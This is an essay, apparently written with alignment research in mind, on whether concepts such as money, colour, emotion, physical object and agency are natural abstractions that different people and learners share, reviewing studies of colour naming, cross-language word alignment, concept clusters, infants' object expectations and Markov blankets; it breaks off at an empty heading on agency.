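### Natural kinds with social causes

Philosophers have usually taken natural kinds to be independent of human minds. On that definition, nothing constitutively constructed could be natural. Richard Boyd proposed a less restrictive account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Robins share a colour, a song and a way of building nests because they interbreed and inherit from common ancestors. No single property is essential, so an albino robin is still a robin. A kind's boundaries can be vague, but the cluster still supports predictions, so someone who hears the song can guess what the nest looks like.

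Several philosophers have described how a social role, rather than a biological process, could be the mechanism in this account. If people share an idea of how a certain kind of person behaves, they treat anyone in that category accordingly, and the treatment encourages the traits they expect. Hacking argued that something like this happened in the American epidemic of multiple personality disorder that began in the 1980s. The cluster of symptoms was a real pattern, but an observer would have been wrong to conclude that it existed in every society.

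Money fits Boyd's account well. People accept it as payment, save it, count it, insure it and steal it, and shared expectations hold these properties together. In November 2016 the Indian government announced that the existing 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes were physically unchanged, but people queued outside banks to get rid of them. A learner that tracked only the notes' physical properties could not have predicted the queues. Any learner that has to predict human behaviour in a modern economy, whatever its own goals, needs something like the concept of money.

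Haslanger suggests calling all such kinds "explanatory", because good explanations rely on them whether or not the kinds themselves depend on minds. Other philosophers reasonably want to keep a stricter sense of "natural", since a concept can be convenient for a mind without matching anything in the world. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions in a space of qualities such as hue and brightness, and counts a concept as natural only if its region is convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green passes this test, but "grue", which covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise, fails because its region splits in two at that date. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that the test measures how efficient a concept is for the mind and cannot separate natural kinds from fictional ones.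 Unicorns, for example, could form a convex region. Money passes the stricter test that unicorns fail, because ignoring money leads to wrong predictions.

The argument from money applies only partly to fairness. To predict strikes, lawsuits and resignations, a learner would have to track what various groups consider fair. It could do this by learning all six conceptions of justice and who holds them, without determining which is right. The learner could then describe people's views of fairness very well, but it couldn't help someone decide which conception a definition should follow.

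### Words and concepts

A different objection to natural abstractions comes from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the meaning of a word lies in how people use it. They use words within many different activities, which he called language games, and these activities change over time. For example, people use "freedom" differently in a court, a prison and a car advertisement. If the word's meaning depends on such activities, it may not correspond to any single abstraction that all learners could find.

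Defenders of the hypothesis reply that it concerns concepts, not words. One word can stand for several natural abstractions in different settings, and a natural abstraction may have no word at all. The things people name are a useful but imperfect clue to which abstractions are natural. The reply is correct, but it also means that if "freedom" stands for five concepts, showing that learners converge on one of them doesn't justify a definition of "freedom".

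The objection can also be restated for concepts, and it then resembles Harwood's argument that learners with different goals form different concepts. Wittgenstein discussed how someone continues a series of numbers. After 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, nearly everyone says 14, but someone counting every second hour on a clock face would say 2, so the examples alone don't determine the rule. Further explanations of the rule can be misread too, and Wittgenstein concluded that people learn through training to continue in the same way.

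Some people who expect different learners to converge on most abstractions make an exception for morality, because they think the world allows indefinitely many valid moral systems. One answer is that the structure of norms might be natural even if the choice of norms is not. Different learners could all find the concepts of a promise, a punishment and a right, without those concepts determining which norms they should adopt.

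### Constructed, variable and disputed

The thing a concept refers to may depend on social practices, the concept's boundary may vary between communities, and people within one community may dispute that boundary. These three properties occur in every combination, but they are easy to confuse because fairness has all of them.

| Example | Is the thing itself constructed? | Does the boundary vary between communities? | Do people within a community dispute it? |
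|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | No | No | No |
| Blue | No | Yes | No |
| Planet | No | No | Yes |
| Death | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checkmate | Yes | No | No |
| The correct side of the road | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handball in football | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and some languages use one word for blue and green, but speakers of each language rarely argue about these categories. Astronomers voted in 2006 to stop counting Pluto as a planet, and some people in many countries still object, so the dispute isn't between nations. Countries differ on whether someone is legally dead when the brain has permanently stopped but a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Americans also disagree about this, and New Jersey makes an exception for people whose religion rejects brain death as a standard.

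Checkmate is socially constructed, but it is the same in every country that plays international chess. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right overnight in 1967, which shows that the correct side could easily have been different, yet Swedish drivers don't dispute which side it is now. Football has one international rule book, but supporters everywhere argue about what counts as handball.

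Agreement between countries is weak evidence that a concept is natural, because an international institution may have produced that agreement. Disagreement about a concept is also weak evidence that the thing it refers to is constructed. Historical research can show whether a practice created something, while comparisons between communities and surveys within them show how much people agree.

If the table's second column were about the idea instead of the thing, "blue", "planet" and "death" would all count as constructed, because people drew their boundaries. Variation between communities would then nearly always imply construction, except where people's eyesight or surroundings caused the difference. Someone who calls death a social construction may mean that societies decide where to draw the line between life and death, which is plausible, or that nobody would die without societies, which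 is implausible.

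## Measuring whether people share a concept

If people have several concepts of something, a machine can't learn *the* human concept of it, and a definition that fits one group's concept would distort another's. Researchers measure how far people share a concept by asking them to name the same samples, judge similarities or write definitions, or by comparing how they use a word in text. These methods can give different answers. For example, two people may define "plant" differently and still sort everything in a garden the same way.

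### Colour names

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the colour words of 20 languages. They counted only basic terms, which are single words that come readily to mind, don't name a shade of another colour and apply to all sorts of objects. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* gives the example of English "blonde", which fails the last test because people use it for hair, wood and very little else. Berlin and Kay found that languages have different numbers of basic terms but tend to put the boundaries in about the same places. They proposed eleven universal categories.

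Some languages fit this proposal badly. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives the example of Zuni, whose speakers have no word for orange and use their word for yellow instead. Speakers of Berinmo use one word for most of what English speakers call green and blue.

Berlin, Kay and a colleague then ran the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages and about 24 speakers of each. Every speaker named 330 coloured chips, one at a time. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* reports that, after two decades of debate, Kay and Terry Regier used these data to show that the similarities between languages are greater than chance would produce.

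Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, offer an explanation. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to work out the colour. More words make the listener more accurate, but they also make the language more complex. Let M be the speaker's slightly blurred impression of a colour, W the word, and Y an exact colour that fits the impression. The best naming system minimises

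I(M; W) − β · I(W; Y)

where I is mutual information. The first term measures complexity. A language that divided the chips cleanly into two equally common categories would have a complexity of 1 bit, and one with eight such categories would have 3 bits. The second term measures accuracy, and β sets how much accuracy is worth. If β is 1 or less, the best system has a single word for everything. As β grows without limit, every chip gets its own word.

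For American English and each surveyed language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which the language came closest to the ideal. The languages fell short of the ideal by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting colour terms. The ideal systems also resembled the real ones, with an average difference of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* independently rebuilt the model, got the same result, and noted that real languages cluster towards the simpler end of the range.

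These results count against both the view that nature alone fixes colour categories and the view that a society can divide colours however it likes. Languages have different values of β, and so different categories. But most of the vast number of ways to sort 330 chips, such as putting half the reds with half the greens, would give a listener very little information, and real languages use a small set of good solutions. Which solutions are good also depends on human vision, since the model takes the distances between colours from studies of human perception.

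Experiments with neural networks suggest how languages might reach these solutions. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which one had to signal to another which colour it had been shown. The networks' vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human ones do, so efficient naming doesn't require a human brain. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found that networks arrived at human-like systems more clearly when they both learned words from earlier networks and used them to communicate than when they did only one of these.

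Averages for a whole language can hide disagreement among its speakers. When researchers showed 23 coloured tiles to Hadza people in Tanzania, the average person named only about half of them, and each tile received about eight different names. But *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that 74% of the groups of tiles that one person called by the same name fell inside a single universal category. *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* points out that the tiles varied widely in vividness, which could have produced part of the pattern.

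The rule for counting words also matters. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* counts a colour term only if at least 60% of a language's speakers use it for some chip. This gives a clear number of terms for each language but leaves out less widely shared words.

### Word meanings across languages

Researchers can show speakers of every language the same color chip, but they have no equivalent sample of "beautiful" to show. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, instead compared the contexts in which people use words. They studied 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using software that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts in each language's Wikipedia.

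For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the word's translation in the other. In English, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful", 0.53 to "love" and 0.51 to "delicate". In French, the similarities between "beau" and the translations of those three words are only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The alignment score is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

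| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Number words, units of time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Branch | 0.12 |

When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53. That average is a better standard for "dog" than a perfect score of 1. By that standard, "dog" is fairly well aligned, and much of its distance from 1 is probably noise.

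Noise can't explain all the differences, though, because random error would not favour similar cultures. Languages aligned better if their speakers' societies were more alike in 92 non-linguistic traits, such as marriage customs and ways of getting food. This held after Thompson and colleagues controlled for shared ancestry and distance. Similar societies may write about similar topics, which could bias the scores, but the main results also held with film subtitles in place of Wikipedia. The scores correlated only modestly with people's own judgements of how similar translated words are (0.33 for 201 Dutch and English pairs).

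Words for numbers and units of time are among the best aligned, which is surprising if you expect nature to produce the most agreement. Counting in tens and dividing the year into months are conventions, but once a society adopts them, they fix how "five" relates to "ten" and "month" to "year". Irregular Danish numbers align slightly less well with other languages than regular ones do. One example is the word for 70, *halvfjerds*, which comes from three and a half twenties.

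Studies disagree about whether people share concrete concepts more than abstract ones. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship, but Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found one in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. UChicago News' *New large-scale data study offers linguistic insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication* gives "hand" and "tree" as examples of meanings that varied less than "democracy" and "truth". Within English, Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, compared the first three words people thought of in response to each of 7,619 nouns. People agreed more about concrete nouns, but the correlation was only 0.166, so concreteness accounts for less than 3% of the variation in agreement.

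People can also share an abstract concept within a language but not across languages. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* describes a program that used brain activity to identify which concept a person was thinking about. Its accuracy for "causality" was 0.89 among English speakers and 0.80 among Mandarin speakers, but 0.62 across the two languages. Mandarin speakers understood "equality" in a more mathematical sense than English speakers did. The samples were small, so the differences may come from the particular people who took part.

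### Emotion words

Many languages have no large collection of text but have dictionaries. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) used dictionaries and word lists to find colexifications, cases where one word covers two concepts. Persian speakers use *ænduh* for both grief and regret, whereas speakers of a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, use *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore see grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

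Jackson and colleagues compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they drew a network that linked two concepts if a language used the same word for both, and divided the network into clusters. They then scored how similar the clusters were between families, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical clusters. The average score was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Families spoken closer together had more similar clusters.

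Even so, whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant best predicted its cluster in the networks of 13 of the 19 language families that Jackson and colleagues could analyse. In the other six, the best predictor was how physically arousing the emotion is. So people everywhere seem to use the same two broad distinctions, but the finer boundaries between "anger", "envy" and "hate" vary.

A later analysis, *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* (Tjuka, Forkel and List, 2024), did not reproduce the gap between emotions and colours. It covered 1,028 language varieties and used a longer list of concepts, with 62 for emotions and 21 for colours. Emotions scored 0.16 and colours 0.14, which was not a significant difference. Body parts scored 0.30. Tjuka and colleagues suggest that the added concepts may have made the colour clusters more varied. If so, the original result depended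 on which colours were on the list.

Colexification is also a crude measure of meaning. English speakers use "funny" for both humorous and odd, as *From Text to Thought* points out, but they can easily tell a good joke from a strange smell. Thompson and colleagues found that their own measure explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in Dutch and English translation ratings as a measure based on colexification did.

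### How many concepts of a finch?

Differences between languages might matter less if everyone who spoke the same language had the same concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about animals and half about politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice.

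When people were asked the same question twice, they gave the same answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues used this figure to decide how much two people's answers could differ while still counting as the same concept. Their statistical model sorts people into clusters. Each person is more likely to be placed in a large cluster than a small one, but can also be placed in a new one. The model therefore tends to produce few clusters, and adds one only when answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency would explain.

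With about 90 people per target, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more a larger sample would reveal, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If a survey turns up many species only once, it has probably missed others. In its simplest form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1) / n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of clusters found, n is the number of people, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of clusters with one and two members. For example, if 100 people form 10 clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is about 14. Marti and colleagues concluded that at least ten to thirty versions of even common nouns exist in the population.

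People aren't necessarily spread evenly among the clusters. The chance that two random people belonged to the same cluster was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. So for some animals, most people share a version of the concept.

People also misjudged how many others agreed with them. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. An engineer who relies on intuition about what "everyone" means by a word would probably make the same mistake.

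In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the model found similar numbers of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The people who disagreed may have had the same concept of a seal but different concepts of grace.

A related problem is that answers to the similarity questions can depend on which features people consider. Someone who thinks about ancestry will say that a penguin is more like a chicken than a whale, and someone who thinks about swimming may say the opposite. Both could know the same facts and pick out the same birds as penguins. The clusters show that people differ in what they find important about an animal, but not that they would disagree about which animals the word covers. Asking people to sort borderline cases would be a better test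 of a definition meant to classify animals.

The number of clusters also depends on the number of questions asked. Enough questions would separate almost any two people, so there is no single correct count of finch concepts. For judging a definition, it is more useful to ask how often people agree on the cases the definition has to settle.

### Telling noise from real difference

Suppose two people agree on 65% of a set of two-option questions. Some of the disagreement is probably carelessness, and repeated questions help to show how much. If people match their own earlier answers 88% of the time, two people with the same settled opinion should also match 88% of the time. Two people with opposite opinions should match 12% of the time, when one of them slips. If s is the share of questions on which their settled opinions agree, then

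0.65 = 0.88s + 0.12(1 − s)

which makes s about 0.70. So they really disagree on about 30% of the questions, and not 35%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of consistency. Marti and colleagues repeated their questions within one session, so people may have remembered their earlier answers. If people matched their own answers only 75% of the time after a month, s would rise to 0.80 and the real disagreement would fall to 20%. Repeating the questions on another day would be a better check.

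Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement of 50% between people, ranging from 33% to 62% for different concepts. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement. If a share p of a large group chooses one of two options, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The gap between the 50% and the 88% therefore doesn't measure how much people really differ, and the clusters are better evidence of real difference.

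### Language models as measuring instruments

Until recently, researchers had to read and code people's own definitions by hand to compare them. They can now use a language model to turn each definition into a vector, then measure the distances between the vectors. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, did this for 125 people, who each wrote a sentence of 100 to 150 characters about each of nine concepts, including "plant", "rose", "game" and "chess".

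The study's scores ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", where 1 means that everyone's definitions are identical. Natural kinds did not score higher, as "plant" scored about the same as "game" (0.789). Nine concepts are too few to settle the question, and most participants were not native English speakers.

Durstewitz and Buehler checked whether the vectors measure anything about how people use concepts. They asked each person which of two descriptions better fitted a concept, such as a tall oak or a small potted orchid for "plant", and predicted that the person would choose the one closer to the person's own definition. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But predictions based on someone else's definition were right 60.6% of the time, so the vectors mostly captured what was common to everyone and very little about the individual.

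They also found that 65% to 73% of the variation in distances came from some people's definitions being consistently far from everyone else's, and took this as support for stable personal concepts. However, each person defined each concept only once, so someone who happened to choose odd wording would look as distinctive as someone with an unusual concept.

A language model may also represent some subjects in finer detail than others. The same distance could then mean a large difference in meaning between two definitions of "plant" and a small one between two definitions of "game". Durstewitz and Buehler found a similar ranking of the concepts with two other models. This rules out a quirk of one model, but all three could share a bias. All three were trained mainly on English and Western web text, so they may be least reliable for comparisons between cultures.

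Using a language model in place of human participants is even riskier. Durstewitz asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the first three words that came to mind for 25 sensitive concepts, 20 times each, and compared its answers with people's. For 22 of the concepts, the model was closer to the average person than people were to one another, as any answer near the middle would be. If one person stands at 0 on a line and another at 10, a model at 5 is 5 away from each, while they are 10 apart. People's answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. A researcher who surveyed the model instead of people would greatly overestimate how much people share these concepts.

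### Why people can still communicate

One objection is that people mostly understand one another. *Mind Melds* points out that conversation would regularly break down if speakers didn't share the meaning of "Pass the salt" well enough. The paper also finds that learning common labels makes people's concepts more alike, so communication may also create some of the agreement it depends on.

But communication requires less agreement than it seems to. To pass the salt, a listener only has to tell it from the other things on the table. The speaker and listener could disagree about whether garlic salt is salt and never find out. *Avoiding Conflict* likewise argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on the concepts behind their words. Experiments with invented signals also suggest this. In *Iconicity Gives Communicators a Head-Start, Even if Only the Producer Experiences It*, the sender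 and receiver in some pairs saw different signals, and only the sender's resembled what they stood for. These pairs did better than pairs who saw the same signals as each other but whose signals bore little resemblance to their meanings. It mattered more that each signal always stood for the same thing.

Successful conversation is good evidence that people agree about typical cases, which are most of what they talk about. People disagree more about unusual cases, as the linguist William Labov found when he asked people to tell cups from bowls. People who both say "vegetable" can shop and cook together for years without deciding whether a tomato is one. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide, because the answer determined the tax on imported tomatoes. It ruled that a tomato is a vegetable, based on the word's ordinary meaning rather than its botanical one.

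## Testing the concept of a physical object

If any everyday concept is a natural abstraction, "physical object" should be. Hardly anyone doubts that a tomato is one thing, or that it still exists when it is shut in the fridge, even though people may disagree about whether it is a vegetable.

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit estimates that an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom at atomic detail. A degree of freedom is one number that can vary, such as the height of a single atom. Twelve numbers are usually enough to predict where a thrown apple will land: six for its position and orientation, as with the water bottle, and six for its velocity and spin. At four bytes per number, those twelve take 48 bytes, while the atomic description would fill forty trillion one-terabyte drives.

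The saving is possible because the atoms in a solid hold one another in place, so the apple keeps its shape as it moves. A learner can store the shape once and update only the twelve numbers. Those numbers are a good summary for predicting movement but a poor one for deciding whether to eat the apple, because they leave out whether it is ripe or has a worm in it.

Kulveit expects the concept of a body in space to appear in animal and human brains, vision models and even video codecs, the programs that compress video. Codecs are an interesting case because nobody designs them to share human concepts. A typical codec divides each frame into small blocks and records which part of an earlier frame each block resembles. This saves space because things mostly look the same after they move. But the blocks are rectangles, and the codec never has to find where an apple ends and the table begins. So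 a system can compress video by exploiting how objects move without having a concept of separate objects.

### Bricks, wagons, clouds and ice

A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once it is known, and that can be worked out from any one part. In a brick, the two parts can be the left and right ends, ignoring a slice in the middle so that no atom in one part touches an atom in the other. Someone who knows the brick's shape can work out the position and orientation of the whole brick from either end. Once these are also known, most of what remains unknown is the vibration of individual atoms, and the vibrations at one end barely help predict those at the other.

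Position and orientation therefore come close to being a natural latent, but the two ends have other things in common. They usually have the same temperature, for example, and often the same colour. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about a picture of a bike, where any small patch is enough to tell the bike's colour. The natural latent for an object is everything that can be learned about its parts from one another, and the object's position is only one component of that.

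Other things hold together less firmly than a brick. Suppose the front one of two railway wagons is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 positions on a track, so specifying its position takes 10 bits. If a rigid bar joins the wagons, the rear wagon's position determines the front wagon's exactly. If the coupling is slack and allows eight equally likely gaps, knowing the rear wagon's position leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the front one's. If the wagons roll independently, all 10 bits remain. A definition of "object" therefore needs a tolerance for how much uncertainty can remain when two wagons count as one object. The right tolerance depends on the use, since 3 bits of slack don't affect a count of trains but do matter to someone standing between the wagons.

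A cloud fails the test in a different way. Its western edge reveals little about the exact shape of its eastern edge. The two halves share the same wind, temperature and humidity, but they share them with much of the clear air around them too, so the natural latent describes the weather and doesn't distinguish the cloud from that air.

Which features of an ice cube persist depends on the timescale. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one part of the state stays fixed over some period while the rest gets scrambled. The fixed part is an approximate natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. Over ten seconds, an ice cube on a plate keeps its shape while its molecules' vibrations change completely. A few hours later, the shape is gone and the puddle doesn't show which way up the cube had been, but the amount of water is nearly the same. After a week, the water has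 evaporated too. Whether the ice cube "still exists" therefore depends on whether we mean its shape or its water.

### What infants expect

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke studied the concept of an object in infants too young to know any words for objects. Infants tend to look longer at things that are new or surprising, so researchers can study their expectations by timing how long they look.

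In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either one long rod or two short ones with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they expected a single rod. They showed no such preference if the original rod had stayed still. Spelke called this cohesion, the expectation that an object's parts stay connected as it moves. Infants also seem to expect continuity, meaning that an object travels along an unbroken path. If something disappears behind one screen and appears from behind another without crossing the space between them, they seem to infer that there are two objects.

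Cohesion and continuity also make an object's position a useful summary. Parts that move together can be described by one position, and an unbroken path makes the next position easy to predict. This match between infants' concept of an object and what makes position useful is evidence that the concept fits the world. Infants' agreement with one another is weaker evidence, because they share a kind of brain.

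Infants don't treat everything as an object. Rips and Hespos (2015) review experiments in which infants also anticipated how nonsolid substances would behave. They suggest that when infants have trouble with substances, the difficulty may be in relating them to objects.

### Shape or material

English grammar separates countable things from stuff, so speakers say "a candle" but "some wax". Japanese, Mandarin and Yucatec Maya don't make this distinction in the same way. In Mandarin, for example, "three pencils" is roughly "three units of pencil". The anthropologist John Lucy argued that Yucatec nouns refer to materials, and that this affects how speakers see things. When shown a cardboard box, English speakers tended to say that a plastic box was more like it than a piece of cardboard was, while Yucatec speakers tended to choose the cardboard.

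In 1997 Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner showed English and Japanese speakers an item with a made-up name and asked which of two others had the same name, one with the same shape or one made of the same material. Both groups chose the same shape for the clearest objects, which were complicated items such as a lemon squeezer. For simple lumps, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, English speakers chose shape and Japanese speakers were divided. For substances such as sand, Japanese speakers chose material and English speakers were divided.

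Li, Dunham and Carey (2009) argued that much of the remaining difference came from the task, because someone who hears a new word has to guess what kind of word it is. As Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) explain, English has more count nouns than mass nouns, so an English speaker can reasonably guess that "blicket" is a count noun and names a countable thing. That guess shows what the speaker knows about English, not whether the lump looks like an object to them. When people sorted items without using words, the differences between speakers of different languages disappeared.

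Imai and Mazuka (2007) had already concluded that people everywhere share the distinction between objects and substances, which is notable because Imai had co-written the original study. Two reviews reach similar conclusions about language and thought in general. *Linguistic relativity* (Wolff and Holmes, 2010) found no support for the idea that language overwrites existing concepts, and *Relations between language and thought* (Gleitman and Papafragou, 2013) concluded that language affects how people process information in the moment but doesn't change their concepts.

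The most recent evidence comes from *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (Lee and Papafragou, 2026). Earlier work found that English speakers notice a rearrangement more often in a picture of a vase than in a picture of clay, presumably because a vase's parts have set places. People also see two parts of an object, such as a table's leg and top, as more distinct than two portions of a substance. Lee and Papafragou found that English and Mandarin speakers share these principles. The Mandarin speakers also knew some English, rating their ability at 5.73 out of 10 on average, but their results didn't depend on their English ability or how long they had lived abroad.

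### The Markov blanket

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues define objects by their boundaries. They use the Markov blanket, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities. Divide a system's variables into an inside Z, an outside S and a boundary B. The boundary is a Markov blanket if the inside and outside are independent given the boundary:

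P(S, Z | B) = P(S | B) · P(Z | B)

Most writers also require B to be the smallest set that does this. The equation has the same form as the mediation condition for a natural latent, but the definition of a Markov blanket has no redundancy condition. The translation theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two learners who use Markov blankets will have matching concepts.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a burglar alarm. A burglar, a cat or a power surge can set it off. A neighbour called John phones if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. Anyone who knows the state of both can ignore the burglar, the cat and the power surge when working out whether John will phone.

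For a more physical example, imagine 100 beads in a row, with a spring between each bead and the next. The beads jiggle at a steady temperature. If the inside is beads 40 to 60, the blanket is beads 39 and 61, because the inside beads affect the rest of the row only through those two. But beads 41 to 60 also have a blanket, and so does bead 17 alone. The row contains nearly 5,000 stretches with a blanket bead on each side and other beads beyond. The definition gives a boundary for any stretch someone chooses, but no way to tell which stretch is an object. The philosopher Marco Facchin made the same objection to blankets in general, arguing that you must already have identified a system to find its blanket.

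### Does the blanket belong to the world or to the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a Markov blanket is a feature of a model. They compare Pearl's blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people use the map but don't exist on the ground. They say Friston and others came to treat blankets as if they were real features of the land, like rivers or mountains.

The main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A tap from a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the nerve cells in the spine that move the leg. In a model with only these variables, the blanket of the brain's command includes the hammer, because both act on the same nerve cells. The doctor's hammer therefore becomes part of the patient's boundary. A more detailed model would add the signal that travels from the stretched muscle to the spine. This signal would replace the hammer in the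 blanket, so the boundary would move even though the hammer and the leg had not changed.

Similar choices affected Friston's 2013 simulation, in which particles floating in a fluid formed a clump with a blanket that looked like a cell membrane. Friston took the eight most strongly connected particles as the inside and calculated the blanket from them, but he could have chosen a different number. The calculation also counted the electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the simulation's other forces.

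Friston replied that no blanket is privileged, but that this doesn't make the divisions arbitrary, because there are many ways to carve nature at its joints. The beads partly support him, since each stretch is independent of the rest of the row given its blanket, whatever anyone thinks. But this doesn't settle which stretch to call an object. *The Emperor Is Naked* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) responded that blankets can identify real boundaries only if there is a stable, non-arbitrary way to match the model to the world, and that existing examples assume there is one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposed a continuum between blankets as useful tools and blankets as real boundaries.

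*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) offers a more practical defence. It accepts that a blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system, and presents an algorithm for choosing between divisions. The algorithm labels each small element as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its environment, and selects the labels that give the simplest description of how everything moves. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse even though the flame's matter is constantly changing. In simple numerical experiments, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls).

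This answers much of the objection, because which description is simplest depends partly on how the system moves. But someone still has to choose what to measure and which kinds of description to consider. Beck and Ramstead also want the results to agree largely with human intuition, so they still judge the algorithm partly by people's existing concept of an object.

### Sandcastles, ships, borders and companies

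Lee and Papafragou point out that people can see the same thing as a sandcastle or as some sand, and that the physical world doesn't determine which description to use. If a child kicks it over, the sandcastle is gone but the sand is still there. Counting raises a similar problem, since someone with two boulders has more stone but fewer stones than someone with six pebbles. In an experiment they describe, English speakers judged who had more "stones" by number and who had more "stone" by volume.

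Repairs make it harder to say what counts as the same object. Suppose a shipyard replaces a wooden ship's planks one by one until none of the originals are left, and a collector builds a second ship out of the old planks. Each ship holds together and has a position, so physics is enough to show there are two objects. The repaired ship has an unbroken path back to the original, while the collector's ship has the original wood. A passenger with a ticket for the ship's next voyage wants the repaired ship, but a historian studying old timber wants the collector's. Under the rule used in modern shipping, the International Maritime Organization gives a ship's hull a number that it keeps through changes of name, owner and flag.

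A border depends even more on rules. The border between Texas and Mexico follows the Rio Grande, which moves. Under a convention of 1884, the border moved with the river if the river's banks wore away gradually, but stayed where it was if the river suddenly cut a new channel. Someone who tracked the river perfectly by satellite but didn't know this rule could still put the border in the wrong place.

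A company has no single position. Its staff, offices and products can all change while it continues to owe the same debts, and a court can dissolve it without any physical change to its property. If two companies merge, their agreement can name one of them as the survivor. Like an apple, though, a company has a few stable facts about it that are useful for many predictions. Its bank, its suppliers and the tax office could each identify it, so it might have an approximate natural latent. But its parts don't have to stay together or move together, and people decide what would end it.

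### What a definition of "object" can capture

The natural part of the concept is that some collections of matter hold together and move as a unit, so a few numbers are enough to predict most of their movement. The mathematics and the evidence from infants and different languages support this. A formal definition based on this cohesion should capture what people mean by "object" for solid things of everyday size, over periods too short for them to melt, rot or need repairs. Whoever writes the definition still has to choose which parts to measure, the timescale and how much looseness to allow.

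The same definition would distort the concept if people used it to count objects or to decide whether something is still the same object after many changes. If a warehouse worker tapes two boxes together, they move as one, so the definition counts them as one object. That works for a robot that has to lift them, but a program that tracks stock should still count two boxes.

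## Testing the concept of agency

Observers have to infer a goal from behaviour, whereas they can measure a brick's position directly. In philosophy, an agent is broadly a being that can act, and the standard theory traces its actions to mental states such as intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* adds that some beings seem to be agents even though they can't act intentionally. Alignment researchers want a definition that also covers machines, but *Decomposing Agency* points out that no formal definition is commonly accepted.

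### Why it helps to treat things as agents

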